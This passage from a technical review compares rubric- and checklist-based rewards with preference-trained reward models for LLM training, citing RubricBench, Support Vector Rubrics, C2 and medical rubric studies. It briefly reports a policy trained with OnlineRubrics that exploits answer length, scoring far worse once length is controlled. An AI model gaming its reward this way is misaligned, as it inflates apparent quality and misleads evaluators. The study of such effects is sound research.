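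Later experiments found a similar benefit. *ARES* (2026) trained a policy with GRPO on the same data under different rewards. The policy averaged 49.5 across benchmarks with a rubric-free judge, 51.8 with a general rubric and 52.7 with question-specific rubrics. Most of the gain came from the general rubric, whereas in the medical experiments a generic rubric added nothing. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combined a judge's overall score with prompt-specific criteria and programs. On RewardBench 2, which tests how well a scorer ranks answers, this raised the judge's result from 80.0 to 85.1, with the biggest gain on precise instructions, from 61.8 to 71.0. GPT-5 wrote the criteria, so some of the gain may reflect a stronger model's knowledge.

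Weng and colleagues kept the overall score in their reward because they expected separately scored criteria to miss how an answer's qualities work together. The original checklists seem to miss something of this kind on AlpacaEval.

### Skywork's lead on AlpacaEval

The Skywork policy scores 44.8 on AlpacaEval, against 36.2 for the checklist policy. Part of this gap probably comes from how a checklist is defined. In Viswanathan's version, the items have to follow from the instruction, and an answer is acceptable if and only if it gets a yes on every item. Such a list sets a minimum standard, so when a request has few constraints, two competent answers will often both satisfy the whole list, and the checklist then gives little information about which is better.

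Two answers to the "dense" request are both correct sentences about a forest. In the first, the trees stand so close together that little sunlight gets through, and in the second, a thick, lush layer of dense vegetation covers the ground. The checklist judge scores them 97.3 and 96.6, while Skywork scores them 33.1 and 8.0. Viswanathan and colleagues regard Skywork's gap as oversensitivity to wording, but many readers might also prefer the first sentence, because it shows what *dense* means while the second uses *thick* and *dense* for the same thing. The checklist has no item for this preference, although one could be written.

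Style bias is the other obvious explanation. AlpacaEval's judge is sensitive to length. An early version of GPT-4 scores 22.1 before the correction for length and 35.3 after. The same correction cuts Skywork's lead over the checklist from 8.6 points to 4.4, so about half of the lead seems to come from length. Other features of style, such as headings or a warmer tone, could explain some of the rest. The Arena-Hard results suggest that style doesn't explain all of it, because controlling for style there increases Skywork's lead from 0.5 points to 1.9. Skywork probably taught the policy some quality that the checklists omit, at least by the standards of the language models that judge these benchmarks.

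In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter model to write a rubric from the prompt and another to compare two answers using it. They rewarded both models when the final verdict matched a recorded preference. The rubrics contain "hard rules", which come from the request, and "principles", which go beyond it. For a question about whether a thumb war is violent, the hard rules are to address thumb wars directly and to consider both physical and psychological violence. The principles include supporting the conclusion with reasons and keeping a respectful tone.

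Xu and colleagues used these verdicts to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. The trained model scored 47.1 on AlpacaEval and 42.5 after length control, slightly ahead of Skywork's 44.8 and 41.5, and also led on IFEval, InFoBench and Arena-Hard. A simpler predecessor from *OpenRubrics* (2025) scored 41.3 after length control, roughly tied with Skywork. So a reward that uses written criteria can match Skywork on the benchmark where the first checklists scored below it.

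The criteria may not contain everything that Skywork had learned, because Xu and colleagues also trained the judge on preferences, and it may have learned some that no rubric includes. Using the learned rubrics with an untrained judge would help separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the judge's training. Xu and colleagues also took Skywork's results from the 2025 study, so other differences in training could have affected the comparison.

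Written criteria don't prevent a policy from exploiting answer length either. Xu and colleagues also list OnlineRubrics, which writes new criteria during training by comparing the policy's own answers. The policy trained this way scored 55.0 on AlpacaEval without length control and 30.4 with it, well below the unmodified model.

### Predicting choices and training a policy

Viswanathan and colleagues also tested the signals on RewardBench. In Chat Hard, the difficult chat category, the checklist chose the preferred answer 80.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for Skywork and 76.8% for ArmoRM. It scored 71.4% in Safety, against Skywork's 93.0%, and 88.5% in Reasoning, against 98.1%. Although the checklist predicted preferences less accurately than Skywork in all three categories, the policy trained with it was better at following explicit constraints.

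The checklists in this test were weaker than those used in training, because the model wrote them from the instruction alone, without seeing flawed answers. The Safety result also has a more specific cause. A checklist written from a harmful request will presumably describe an answer that complies with it, whereas the preferred answer may be a refusal. Viswanathan and colleagues say that checklists aren't a substitute for safety training. A checklist item about when to refuse could close some of the gap.

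Even with better checklists, a scorer that predicts choices more accurately could be less useful in training, for instance if its errors are systematic. Suppose one scorer ranks 90% of pairs correctly, but all its mistakes favor long answers that break a word limit. Another ranks only 80% correctly, but its mistakes are random. Over thousands of pairs, the second scorer's mistakes will largely cancel out, while the first scorer's will train the policy to ignore word limits.

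The size of the score gaps also matters, because the training procedure keeps the pairs with the largest gaps. Pairwise accuracy records only which answer scored higher. Skywork scored the two forest sentences 25.1 points apart, almost the same as its gap between the correct Spanish translation and the jumble of fragments (25.5). If both pairs are kept, the policy is trained as much on phrasing as on answering the question. The checklist scored the forest sentences less than a point apart, so that pair would be unlikely to be selected for training.

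The training pairs also differ from those in a benchmark. In training, both answers come from the same small model, so a scorer needs to be good at telling that model's mistakes apart, while a benchmark can include pairs that differ in other ways. Viswanathan and colleagues note that earlier studies had also found a reward model's accuracy to be a poor guide to the policy it would produce. The Nvidia team reported something similar for its own reward models.

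The accuracy figures are more relevant to how much preference can be put into words, and the reward models do better on them. The success on FollowBench shows that checklists direct training toward what users explicitly asked for, but not that they capture more of what people prefer.

### Comparisons on more equal terms

The 2025 comparison gave the checklists an advantage. A large model wrote them for the prompts used in training, while Skywork and ArmoRM were used as released, and nobody fitted a reward model to human choices on those prompts. Better reward models have also appeared since. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists a close relative of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model at 75.3% on RewardBench 2 and a newer one with 8 billion parameters at 84.1%. But some later work, including *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), still uses the older Skywork and ArmoRM as baselines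 for policy training.

Jia and colleagues ran a more closely matched experiment. They trained the same large policy on the same prompts and changed only the reward. One version used a preference-trained reward model. In a second, a judge read two answers, noted how they differed, wrote weighted criteria about those differences and scored each criterion from −2 to 2. The judge followed a general guideline when writing the criteria, and programs checked hard constraints. A third version used the same principles but scored each answer separately.

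| | Preference-trained reward model | Criteria, answers scored separately | Criteria, answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (many instructions at once) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (grading creative writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
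| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

The rubric-trained policy scores 2.9 points higher than the preference-trained model on average, but JudgeMark-v2 contributes more than two-thirds of that gain. It tests how well the policy grades writing, and a policy trained by a careful grader would be expected to get better at grading. Most of the remaining gain is on IFScale, another test of explicit instructions. On EQ-Bench, the preference-trained model is ahead by a point. Jia and colleagues also observe that the rubric-trained policy takes clearer positions and expresses more emotion than the neutral-sounding alternative. Only some users would like that, and these five benchmarks don't measure how many.

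They also compared how well the two kinds of signal predict choices when built on the same model, Qwen3-8B. The preference-trained version, a newer Skywork model fitted to 26 million pairs, averaged 77.6% on four benchmarks, and the rubric system, with no training of the judge, averaged 82.6%. The rubric system led by 9.8 points on RM-Bench and 16.1 on JudgeBench, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, describe as mainly about correctness. It trailed by 3.1 points on RewardBench 2 and by 2.9 on the Chinese part of PPE Preference (73.5% to 76.4%). The latter covers more than 40 kinds of everyday request and comes closest of the four to measuring ordinary taste.

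With a judge of 235 billion parameters, the rubric system reached 82.3% on the same Chinese data, ahead of the best Skywork model's 79.6%. When the judge had to write its criteria from the prompt, before seeing the answers, accuracy was only 75.5%. As with the flawed sample answers in the 2025 study, relevant criteria seem much easier to find with the answers in view. But Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that can see both answers may already lean toward one of them and write criteria that fit. The added accuracy would then come from the judge's unstated preference, and the criteria would only justify it afterward. The team also marked what it considered obvious labeling errors in the Chinese data, partly by consulting other language models, which could slightly favor a language-model judge.

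*RLBFF* compares two ways of training reward models on the same prompts and answers. People had written short critiques of each answer, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues used a language model to extract principles from them, such as clarity or accuracy, and whether the answer met each one. They report that reward models trained on these judgments can outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on preferences over the same answers. This suggests that people's stated reasons contain useful information that their choices alone don't. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because up to three paragraphs of criticism per answer contain more information than a single choice. It also covers only reward models, not policies trained on them.

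None of the policy results in these comparisons comes from people choosing between the two policies' answers. A more direct test would use one set of human choices both to fit a reward model and to derive criteria, then train one copy of a policy with each, on the same prompts. People who hadn't seen the criteria would then compare the answers. The test should include requests with few explicit constraints, because Skywork led on those in 2025 and a checklist of requirements gives the least guidance there.

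## RubricBench: criteria written by people and criteria written by models

Language models wrote most of the criteria in the experiments so far, so a rubric that predicts choices badly may only show that the model wrote poor criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares model-written criteria with human-written ones for the same 1,147 preference pairs. The same judge chooses between the two responses with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote, and with the human one, so a difference in accuracy between the two rubrics has to come from the criteria.

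### Choosing the pairs and writing the criteria

The pairs come from three existing collections, HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2. General chat makes up 36.5% of them, coding 23.9%, science and mathematics 23.8%, instruction following 8.8% and safety 7.0%. Zhang and colleagues considered most pairs in these collections too easy and kept only those that met at least one of three conditions. The first was that the instruction combined several requirements, some of them unstated. The second was that the rejected response looked better than the preferred one because it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. The third was that several judge models, when asked to reason about the pair, produced at least two distinct errors, such as an invented step.

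Nine annotators, a mix of practitioners and doctoral students, wrote the rubrics. For each instruction, two of them each drafted a list of yes-or-no questions, working independently and without seeing either response. A senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping the criteria on which there was consensus and dropping any that seemed subjective, ambiguous or inessential. The finished rubrics have 2 to 10 criteria, usually 4 to 6, and no weights.

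The annotators wrote their criteria without seeing the responses, so they had to work out from the instruction what a good answer would need. They couldn't simply describe the winner, as Jia and colleagues' judge may have done when it wrote criteria with both answers in view. For example, a walking tour for elderly people should include rest breaks and accessible routes, though the request mentions neither, and an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon. Few people would think to put such requirements in a request, but they are easy to state once someone asks what a good answer needs.

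### The same judge with and without human criteria

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge picked the response that people preferred. A coin toss would score 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
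| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Replacing a judge's own criteria with human ones added between 22 and 28 points. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge with a rubric, did far better with human criteria than any stronger model did with its own. Three older reward models, ArmoRM (50.3%), InternLM2-Reward (47.3%) and Tulu-3 (47.1%), did no better than chance.

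Newer models have improved only slightly on these baselines. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 61.0% for a later Skywork reward model. GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% with no rubric and 60.3% with a rubric it wrote itself. The paper also repeats the main comparison for GPT-OSS-120B and finds a gap of 24.1 points, so the result doesn't depend on one team's prompts.

Writing a rubric first raised DeepSeek-v3.2's score by 19 points and Gemini-3-Flash's by less than two, but didn't improve GPT-5.4's. A self-written rubric probably works as a reminder. It can make a model apply important criteria that it can already identify but would otherwise skip. It doesn't help a model that would have applied them anyway, and it can't supply criteria that the model fails to identify.

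More computation didn't close the gap. Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy stayed between 56.7% and 57.5% as it sampled more rubrics for each instruction, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32. Having the models revise their rubrics changed accuracy by at most a point. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from the human rubric, and 85.3% with up to eight.

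More elaborate ways of generating rubrics haven't made much difference either. The *Rubricon* pipeline has GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds criteria for flaws the draft missed and removes misleading criteria. The resulting rubrics picked the preferred response 59.8% of the time. A coding agent free to build rubrics by any method reached 59.3%, not a meaningful difference given standard errors of almost two points. These figures count only pairs whose rubric scores differ by more than 0.10, so they aren't strictly comparable with Zhang's.

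### What the models left out

Gemini-3-Flash's results by type of request suggest what its criteria lacked.

| | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Science and mathematics | 65.2 | 84.4 |
| Coding | 59.0 | 88.2 |
| Chat | 54.4 | 82.1 |
| Safety | 25.3 | 91.3 |

The gap is smallest in instruction following, where users tend to spell out their requirements. This fits Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis that models check explicit instructions well but miss the unstated rules that experts consider important.

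Gemini chose the wrong response in three-quarters of the safety pairs when it used its own criteria. In one pair, the user asked for a detailed description of a real celebrity's headless body. The human rubric required a brief, respectful refusal, while a model-written one required sensory detail and so favored the response that complied. The checklists in the 2025 instruction-following study probably did badly on safety for the same reason. But the benchmark has few safety pairs, and they account for less than five points of the 27-point gap between Gemini's criteria and the human ones.

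In a coding example, a user wanted Java code to convert SQL database queries into MongoDB queries and "handle all the cases". The human rubric required the response to say that covering every case is unrealistic and to define which ones it supports. The model-written rubric made handling all the cases a requirement and also required particular software libraries, so it favored a partial converter presented as complete over a response that acknowledged its limits. In a chat example, a user typed "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", giving no interest rate. The human criteria called for asking about the rate, while the model's criteria checked the arithmetic and favored a response that had assumed 3%.

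Zhang and colleagues also matched the human and model-written rubrics item by item. Five rubric-writing methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human one. Most of these unmatched criteria were probably reasonable things to check that didn't decide which response was better, so the team's term for them, "hallucinations", seems too harsh. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was, only 17.9% of the model-written ones got the lowest mark, compared with 10.1% of the human ones.

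Before seeing any responses, people wrote down the criteria that the models missed, and the judges were able to apply them. Those criteria could therefore be put into words, even in the strict sense that depends on the judge. A researcher with only the model-written rubrics would have found the judge wrong on about four pairs in ten and might have concluded that much of human preference can't be put into words.

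The models may already have the relevant knowledge. If asked directly, Gemini would probably answer that elderly walkers need places to rest. If selecting criteria is the harder part, as *The Coverage Selection Gap* found, that would explain why 32 rubrics did no better than four, since a larger pool contains more distracting criteria as well as more good ones. By learning from other preference pairs which criteria to use, Sun and colleagues reached 82.8%, compared with 83.1% for human criteria.

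### The pairs that human criteria get wrong

Even with human criteria, the best judges are wrong on about 15% of the pairs, or roughly 170 of them. These errors are better evidence of the limits of stated criteria than errors made with model-written criteria, because the simplest explanation, that the criteria were badly written, no longer applies.

To help separate the judge's errors from other errors, two people did the judge's task on 100 randomly chosen pairs, using either the human criteria or criteria written by Gemini.

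| | Human criteria | Gemini's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| People judging | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini judging | 83% | 54% |

With human-written criteria, Gemini disagreed with the recorded preference on 17 of the 100 pairs, and people disagreed on about 8. Roughly half of Gemini's errors therefore seem to come from applying the criteria badly, but with so few pairs, each figure could be off by several points.

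Some of the judges' errors are obvious. In one coding task, the rubric required a complete replacement for a function that places planets. The judge noted that one response contained only a fragment, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

Other errors that Zhang and colleagues attribute to the judge look more like gaps in the rubric. One request called for a screenplay and a real NFL quarterback. One response was a screenplay about an invented player, and the other named a real college player but wasn't a screenplay. The judge chose the screenplay because it met four of the five criteria. Zhang and colleagues say the judge prioritized the criteria wrongly, but the rubric doesn't assign priorities. In a pair about hydration, both responses met every criterion, so the judge chose the one whose advice it rated healthier. Whatever made people prefer one of them is missing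 from the rubric. The annotators may have overlooked it, the reviewer may have removed it as subjective, or it may be impossible to put into words.

Some of the recorded preferences may also be wrong, and the filtering makes this more likely. Suppose the better response is longer in 700 of 1,000 pairs, and 5% of the labels are wrong regardless of length. A filter that keeps only pairs in which the rejected response is longer will keep 285 correctly labeled pairs and 35 mislabeled ones. The error rate rises from 5% to 11% because a wrong label can make a pair look misleading.

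The 8% of pairs on which people disagreed with the labels therefore combines bad labels, missing criteria, mistakes by the people judging, and any preference that can't be stated. A third condition, in which people judged the same pairs without a rubric, would help to separate these. If they also matched about 92% of the labels, noise would probably explain most of the remaining 8%. If they matched clearly more, the rubric would be leaving out something that people can see. We know the people in the experiment mostly followed the rubric rather than their own taste, because they agreed with the labels only 61% of the time when given Gemini's criteria.

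### How the selection shapes the result

The 35-point difference between the best human-rubric result and ArmoRM isn't a fair measure of how much better rubrics are than preference-trained reward models. Reward models tend to learn that people like long, well-formatted and confident answers, and the filters favored pairs in which this is misleading. Jia and colleagues list a newer Skywork model of the same size as Sun's at 84.1% on RewardBench 2, one of the sources of these pairs, compared with 61.0% here. DeepSeek's 38.8% without a rubric also suggests that the pairs are misleading, since a judge can score that far below chance only if something systematically misleads it.

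The filter for reasoning errors put judge models at a similar disadvantage, but no filter selected pairs on which human criteria fail. A benchmark built from such pairs would presumably make human rubrics look weak and might favor reward models. RubricBench shows that written criteria can correct for misleading length and style, but not how well they would predict an ordinary sample of choices.

For the same reason, the 85% figure doesn't estimate how much of their preferences people can put into words. Many of the instructions have several requirements that a judge can check, so the pairs are well suited to stated criteria. The reviewers also removed subjective criteria, which could have described qualities such as wit or warmth. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no checklists may not capture quality in highly subjective tasks such as creative writing.

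The safety pairs raise a separate question of whose preference the label records. The person who asked about the celebrity would presumably have chosen the response that complied. The refusal is labeled better because it follows a rule about what models should do, and such a rule is already close to a written criterion.

### When a judge follows bad criteria

In RubricBench, most judges did at least slightly better with their own criteria than with none. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) reports that such criteria can also lower accuracy. Kawabata and Sugawara trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Tulu 3 and Qwen3, to reason about a pair of responses and then choose one. When they added self-generated rubrics, the Tulu judge's average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 55.0% to 52.8%, while the Qwen judge's rose from 74.7% to 75.6%.

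Individual rubrics can have larger effects than these averages suggest, in both directions. Kawabata and Sugawara took difficult pairs from RM-Bench, in which the worse response has the more attractive style, and generated five rubrics for each. GPT-5 graded the rubrics, and the team used 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric and one bad one. Good rubrics raised the Tulu judge's accuracy from 50.3% to 58.5%, and bad ones lowered it to 39.6%. Qwen's accuracy was 61.0% without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. A randomly chosen rubric changed accuracy by two points or less.

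GPT-5 graded each rubric partly on how well it distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one, so a rubric could earn a higher grade by pointing to the known answer. The experiment therefore can't show how much accuracy someone could gain by writing better criteria in advance. It does show that judges follow the criteria they get, even when they would have chosen correctly without them. A judge's low score with a rubric can therefore mean that the criteria are misleading, not just incomplete.

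Rubrics from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, raised the Tulu judge's average from 55.0% to 70.4%. But the larger model, like Jia and colleagues' judge, was given both responses before it wrote the rubric, so the criteria may simply reflect which response it preferred.

Kawabata and Sugawara trained the judge to decide whether a rubric is helpful or misleading before using it, and to judge without it if it is misleading. They also trained the rubric writer. Together these changes raised the averages to 58.3% for Tulu and 78.5% for Qwen. When they left the misleading rubrics out of training, most of the improvement disappeared. How well a set of criteria predicts choices therefore depends partly on whether the judge can recognize and ignore bad criteria.

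### How close models come to physicians' criteria

The RubricBench criteria mostly require common sense and some knowledge of the subject. In medicine, a model may also lack the experience that tells a physician what to look for. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for 300 HealthBench conversations and compared them with the rubrics physicians had written. By their similarity measure, 56% of the physicians' criteria had no adequate match in the model's rubrics, and 56% of the model's criteria had no adequate match in the physicians' rubrics.

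In one question, a woman in labor at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asked what to do if there were complications. The model's criteria were sensible but general, such as recommending immediate transfer and acknowledging uncertainty. The physicians' criteria included telling her that staff at the post would arrange the transfer and explaining what to do about heavy bleeding after the birth. They also penalized advice to perform maneuvers that a woman in labor can't do on herself. Like the rest breaks on the walking tour, that last criterion is obvious once someone has written it. But it reads as though a physician had seen an answer that made the mistake, in which case a model working only from the question had less information.

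The model's rubric also has a scoring error. Five of its ten criteria carry negative points even though they describe good behavior, such as not downplaying the urgency. The positive points add up to 17 and the negative ones to −17, so an answer that does everything right scores zero if a judge applies the rubric literally. Errors like this may help explain why human-written answers averaged −0.035 with the model's rubrics and 0.366 with the physicians'. The samples in the first version of *Rubrics as Rewards* had the same inconsistency. It is unrelated to whether the physicians' preferences can be put into words.

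Dhole and Agichtein then gave the model 20 rubrics that physicians had written for similar questions. The share of physicians' criteria missing from the model's rubrics fell from 56% to 41%. The rank correlation between the scores that the two kinds of rubric gave the same answers rose from 0.43 to 0.55, where 1 means identical rankings. Fine-tuning the model on physicians' rubrics gave a correlation of only 0.46. Written examples can therefore teach a model some of what physicians look for, although the new rubrics were more repetitive.

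*Rubricon* tested a stronger rubric writer, GPT-5.1, by using its rubrics to rank eight models' answers to the same question. On HealthBench, the correlation with rankings from physicians' rubrics was 0.39, even though the pipeline had human-written example answers to work from. Two physicians writing independently wouldn't produce identical rubrics either, so a correlation of 1 isn't a realistic target. Having several experts write separate rubrics for the same questions would show how much of the remaining disagreement is specific to models. The two independent drafts behind each RubricBench rubric could already provide this comparison for everyday requests.

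## Criteria extracted from preference pairs and how much of the choice they recover

A model that writes criteria from the request alone has to predict what people will care about, whereas a recorded choice provides evidence of it. If people preferred a walking tour with rest breaks to one without, a model given both tours and the choice can infer that rest breaks matter, even if it would never have listed them without seeing the choice.

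Several teams turn collections of preference pairs into written criteria. The basic procedure is to show a language model a pair, tell it which response people chose and ask what separates the two. A judge then compares the responses using the suggested criteria, and the criteria that lead it to the recorded choice go into a pool. Different pairs produce many versions of the same criterion, so the last step is to merge duplicates.

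### From choices to criteria

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this procedure, first published as Auto-Rubric, that doesn't train any model. If the judge picks the wrong response, the model revises the criteria and the judge tries again, for up to ten revisions. The procedure goes through the pairs in batches of ten.

To remove duplicates, the team converts each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A program then builds up a set of criteria, R, by repeatedly adding the one that most increases this quantity:

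C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

E contains the vectors, I is the identity matrix, ε is a fixed tolerance and |R| is the number of criteria in the set. The determinant grows with the volume the vectors span. The vectors for "is accurate" and "contains no errors" point in nearly the same direction, so adding the second barely increases the volume, while adding a criterion about tone increases it a lot. Because the formula divides by |R|, adding similar criteria eventually lowers C. With HelpSteer3, a public collection of human-annotated pairs, this happened quickly. The team stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria, which it grouped under five headings.

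As a judge, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B averaged 81.8% on four benchmarks of preference pairs without these criteria and 84.6% with them. A Skywork reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, averaged 82.0%. Because the criteria came from only 70 pairs, Xie and colleagues calculate a 370,000-fold reduction in data and conclude that preference signals are "highly compressible". But the criteria added only 2.8 points to a judge that already nearly matched the reward model, so most of the signal came from the judge's earlier training. Two stronger judges gained similar amounts, 3.8 and 2.5 points. Another Skywork model with 8 billion parameters averaged 90.9%, well above any of the judges, so the criteria hadn't captured everything a model can learn from choices.

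Criteria extracted from GPT-4's ratings worked nearly as well as those extracted from human choices (84.4% against 84.6%). They probably consist mostly of standards that people and GPT-4 share, such as accuracy and relevance.

Putting the lesson of a pair into words helped. When the team instead showed the judges five preference pairs as examples, accuracy fell by one to three points for all three judges. Reference answers in the medical experiments were also more useful after a model turned them into criteria. The exact extraction method seems to matter less. Xie and colleagues also tested the earlier method from *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025), which compresses preference data into a short list of principles. It reached 84.5% with the smallest judge, although the newer method did better with the two larger ones.

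### A reason that fits and a reason that predicts

More than 90% of Xie's criteria led the judge to the recorded choice within three to five revisions. Chance could explain some of these successes, because the process stops as soon as a criterion succeeds. A coin tossed up to four times comes up heads at least once 94% of the time. The judge's choices aren't random like coin tosses, though, and checking against the recorded choice improved the final criteria by 2.3 points on one of two benchmarks. On the other, revising without checking worked almost as well. Even when a criterion passes the check, people may have chosen for another reason.

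*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) relies entirely on reasons GPT-4o gave after being told which answer had won. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou used 18,319 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. GPT-4o gave 4,469 different likely reasons for the votes. Merging similar reasons and dropping categories that applied to less than 1% of the conversations left 21 categories. Clarity applied to 48% of the conversations, thoroughness to 39%, accuracy to 29% and conciseness to 15%.

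The 21 categories cover more than 89% of the 4,469 reasons GPT-4o gave for users' choices. According to the abstract, they capture that share of "preference variation across individuals", but the figure doesn't measure whether GPT-4o understood the users correctly. Vodrahalli and colleagues checked the reasons with 50 people, who each looked at 20 conversations and could select one or more of six explanations. The raters picked GPT-4o's reason about 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" 8% of the time. However, they also knew which answer had won, so they were judging whether a reason sounded plausible for a known result.

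The extracted criteria include both thoroughness and conciseness. Thoroughness can explain why a long answer beat a short one, and conciseness can explain the opposite result, so together they can account for almost any such comparison after the fact. They can't predict a new comparison unless someone decides in advance how much each matters for a given request.

The categories do contain some information. When the team trained models only on pairs where GPT-4o had attributed the user's choice to conciseness, the models' answers became 60% shorter. GPT-4o had evidently found pairs in which the chosen answer was more concise, but this doesn't show that users chose those answers because they were concise.

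### Support Vector Rubrics

The method that Sun and colleagues call Support Vector Rubrics fixes these decisions before it sees any new response. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reads about 36,600 pairs from HelpSteer3 and, for each, proposes two to six criteria that the preferred response meets more fully than the rejected one. After merging and pruning, this leaves a bank of 1,024 criteria with an average length of 15 words. For a prompt x and responses A and B, the method calculates a margin:

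F(x, A, B) = α₁(x)w₁z₁ + α₂(x)w₂z₂ + … + α_M(x)w_M z_M

Each term belongs to one of the M criteria in the bank. The first factor, α(x), is the criterion's relevance to this prompt, which is zero for most criteria. The weight w is the criterion's general importance and is the same for every prompt. The last factor, z, comes from a judge that marks each response as passing or failing the criterion and also states which response is better on it. If only A passes, z gains 1, and if only B passes, it loses 1. The stated preference adds 0.25 for A or subtracts 0.25 for B, so z runs from −1.25 to 1.25. A wins if F is positive.

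In one RubricBench example, the user asked for a polite email explaining that they have no partners yet and will follow up later. Response A does this in a paragraph, while B adds topics the user never mentioned. Suppose the method gives "sticks to the requested content" a relevance of 0.7 and a weight of 2, and "covers all useful information" a relevance of 0.3 and a weight of 1. If A clearly wins on the first and B on the second, with each clear win scored as 1.25, F is 0.7 × 2 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 1 × 1.25, or about 1.4, which favors A. These numbers are invented, but the method did choose A, as people had.

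A small neural network, the selector, calculates the relevance values from the words in the prompt. Training adjusts the selector and the weights to minimize log(1 + e^(−F)) over the recorded choices. This is the Bradley-Terry objective with F in place of the difference between two scores. The model's only information about the responses comes from a judge's verdicts on written criteria, so it is a good test of how much of human preference such criteria can capture.

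The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends only on the most borderline examples. After each round of training, Sun and colleagues collect the pairs the method gets wrong or gets right by a small margin. For each pair, GPT-OSS writes another response that looks plausible but is substantively worse than the preferred one. The team keeps whichever inferior response comes closest to beating the preferred one, asks GPT-OSS for criteria that would separate the two, and trains again. After three rounds, the bank of criteria is fixed. For a new prompt, the method picks six criteria without looking at the responses.

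On RubricBench, this method scored 82.8%, almost 22 points above both a recent Skywork reward model and GPT-5.4 judging without criteria. The table shows the results with GPT-OSS as the judge throughout.

| Criteria given to the judge | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2 |
| Its own, written from the prompt | 59.0 |
| Learned, with six equal weights | 64.3 |
| Learned, from a bank of descriptions of good responses | 73.5 |
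| Learned, with each response scored separately | 79.7 |
| Learned, using only the top criterion | 81.5 |
| Learned, full method | 82.8 |
| Written by people | 83.1 |

### How much of the gain is words

The full method beats the judge's own criteria by 23.8 points, but with equal weights the lead is only 5.3 points. Most of the gain therefore comes from the learned weights. They seem to help mainly by identifying the one criterion that decides the case, because that criterion alone gives 81.5%. With equal weights, five less relevant criteria can together outweigh it.

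RubricBench's annotators made the same selection without weights by leaving out whatever didn't matter for the request, so people can put at least some of this selection into words. The selector's way of choosing might also be written as rules, such as checking first for a finished text when the user asks for a rewrite, but nobody has written out such rules and tested them.

The wording of the criteria also matters. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-OSS to describe what makes a good response, instead of what separates the two responses, accuracy fell by 9.3 points even though they still learned the weights. Four judges that played no part in building the bank reached between 77.4% and 82.4% accuracy with it. Criteria that only labeled habits specific to GPT-OSS would probably have been less useful to other models.

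An unstated overall impression, which could lead the judge to favor the same response on every criterion, seems to contribute little to the gain. Accuracy fell by only 3.1 points when the judge scored each response separately instead of comparing the two. The judge's overall impression couldn't explain much of the gain anyway, since without criteria it was right on just 55.2% of the pairs. The judge's own criteria reached only 59.0%, even with the side-by-side comparison.

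Sun's count of which criteria the method used is harder to explain. Coding, science and mathematics make up almost half of RubricBench, but the selector picked coding criteria only 32 times and science criteria twice. It picked safety criteria 14,603 times, although few of the pairs concern safety. The counts add up to far more than six per pair, so they may not measure quite what Sun describes. Still, accuracy was 83% on coding and 82% on science, apparently with hardly any criteria about either. One safety criterion, that the response avoid misinformation, would also rule out a wrong explanation of code, but it isn't obvious why such a broad criterion would raise the judge's accuracy on coding from 59% to 83%. Replacing the text of the selected criteria with the text of other criteria, while keeping the weights, would show how much the wording contributes.

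The learned criteria may also have benefited from training on HelpSteer3, which is one of the three sources of RubricBench's pairs. Sun and colleagues removed the 4.86% of training examples that shared a run of 13 words with a test benchmark. This catches copied text, but not reworded requests or habits that the same annotators brought to both sets. The results by category are somewhat reassuring. "General", "code" and "STEM" are HelpSteer3's own divisions. If these labels do mark the source, familiar data should have helped the learned criteria in those categories, but they got seven fewer pairs right there than the human criteria did. Reporting accuracy separately for each source would settle the question.

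### Where human criteria and learned criteria fail

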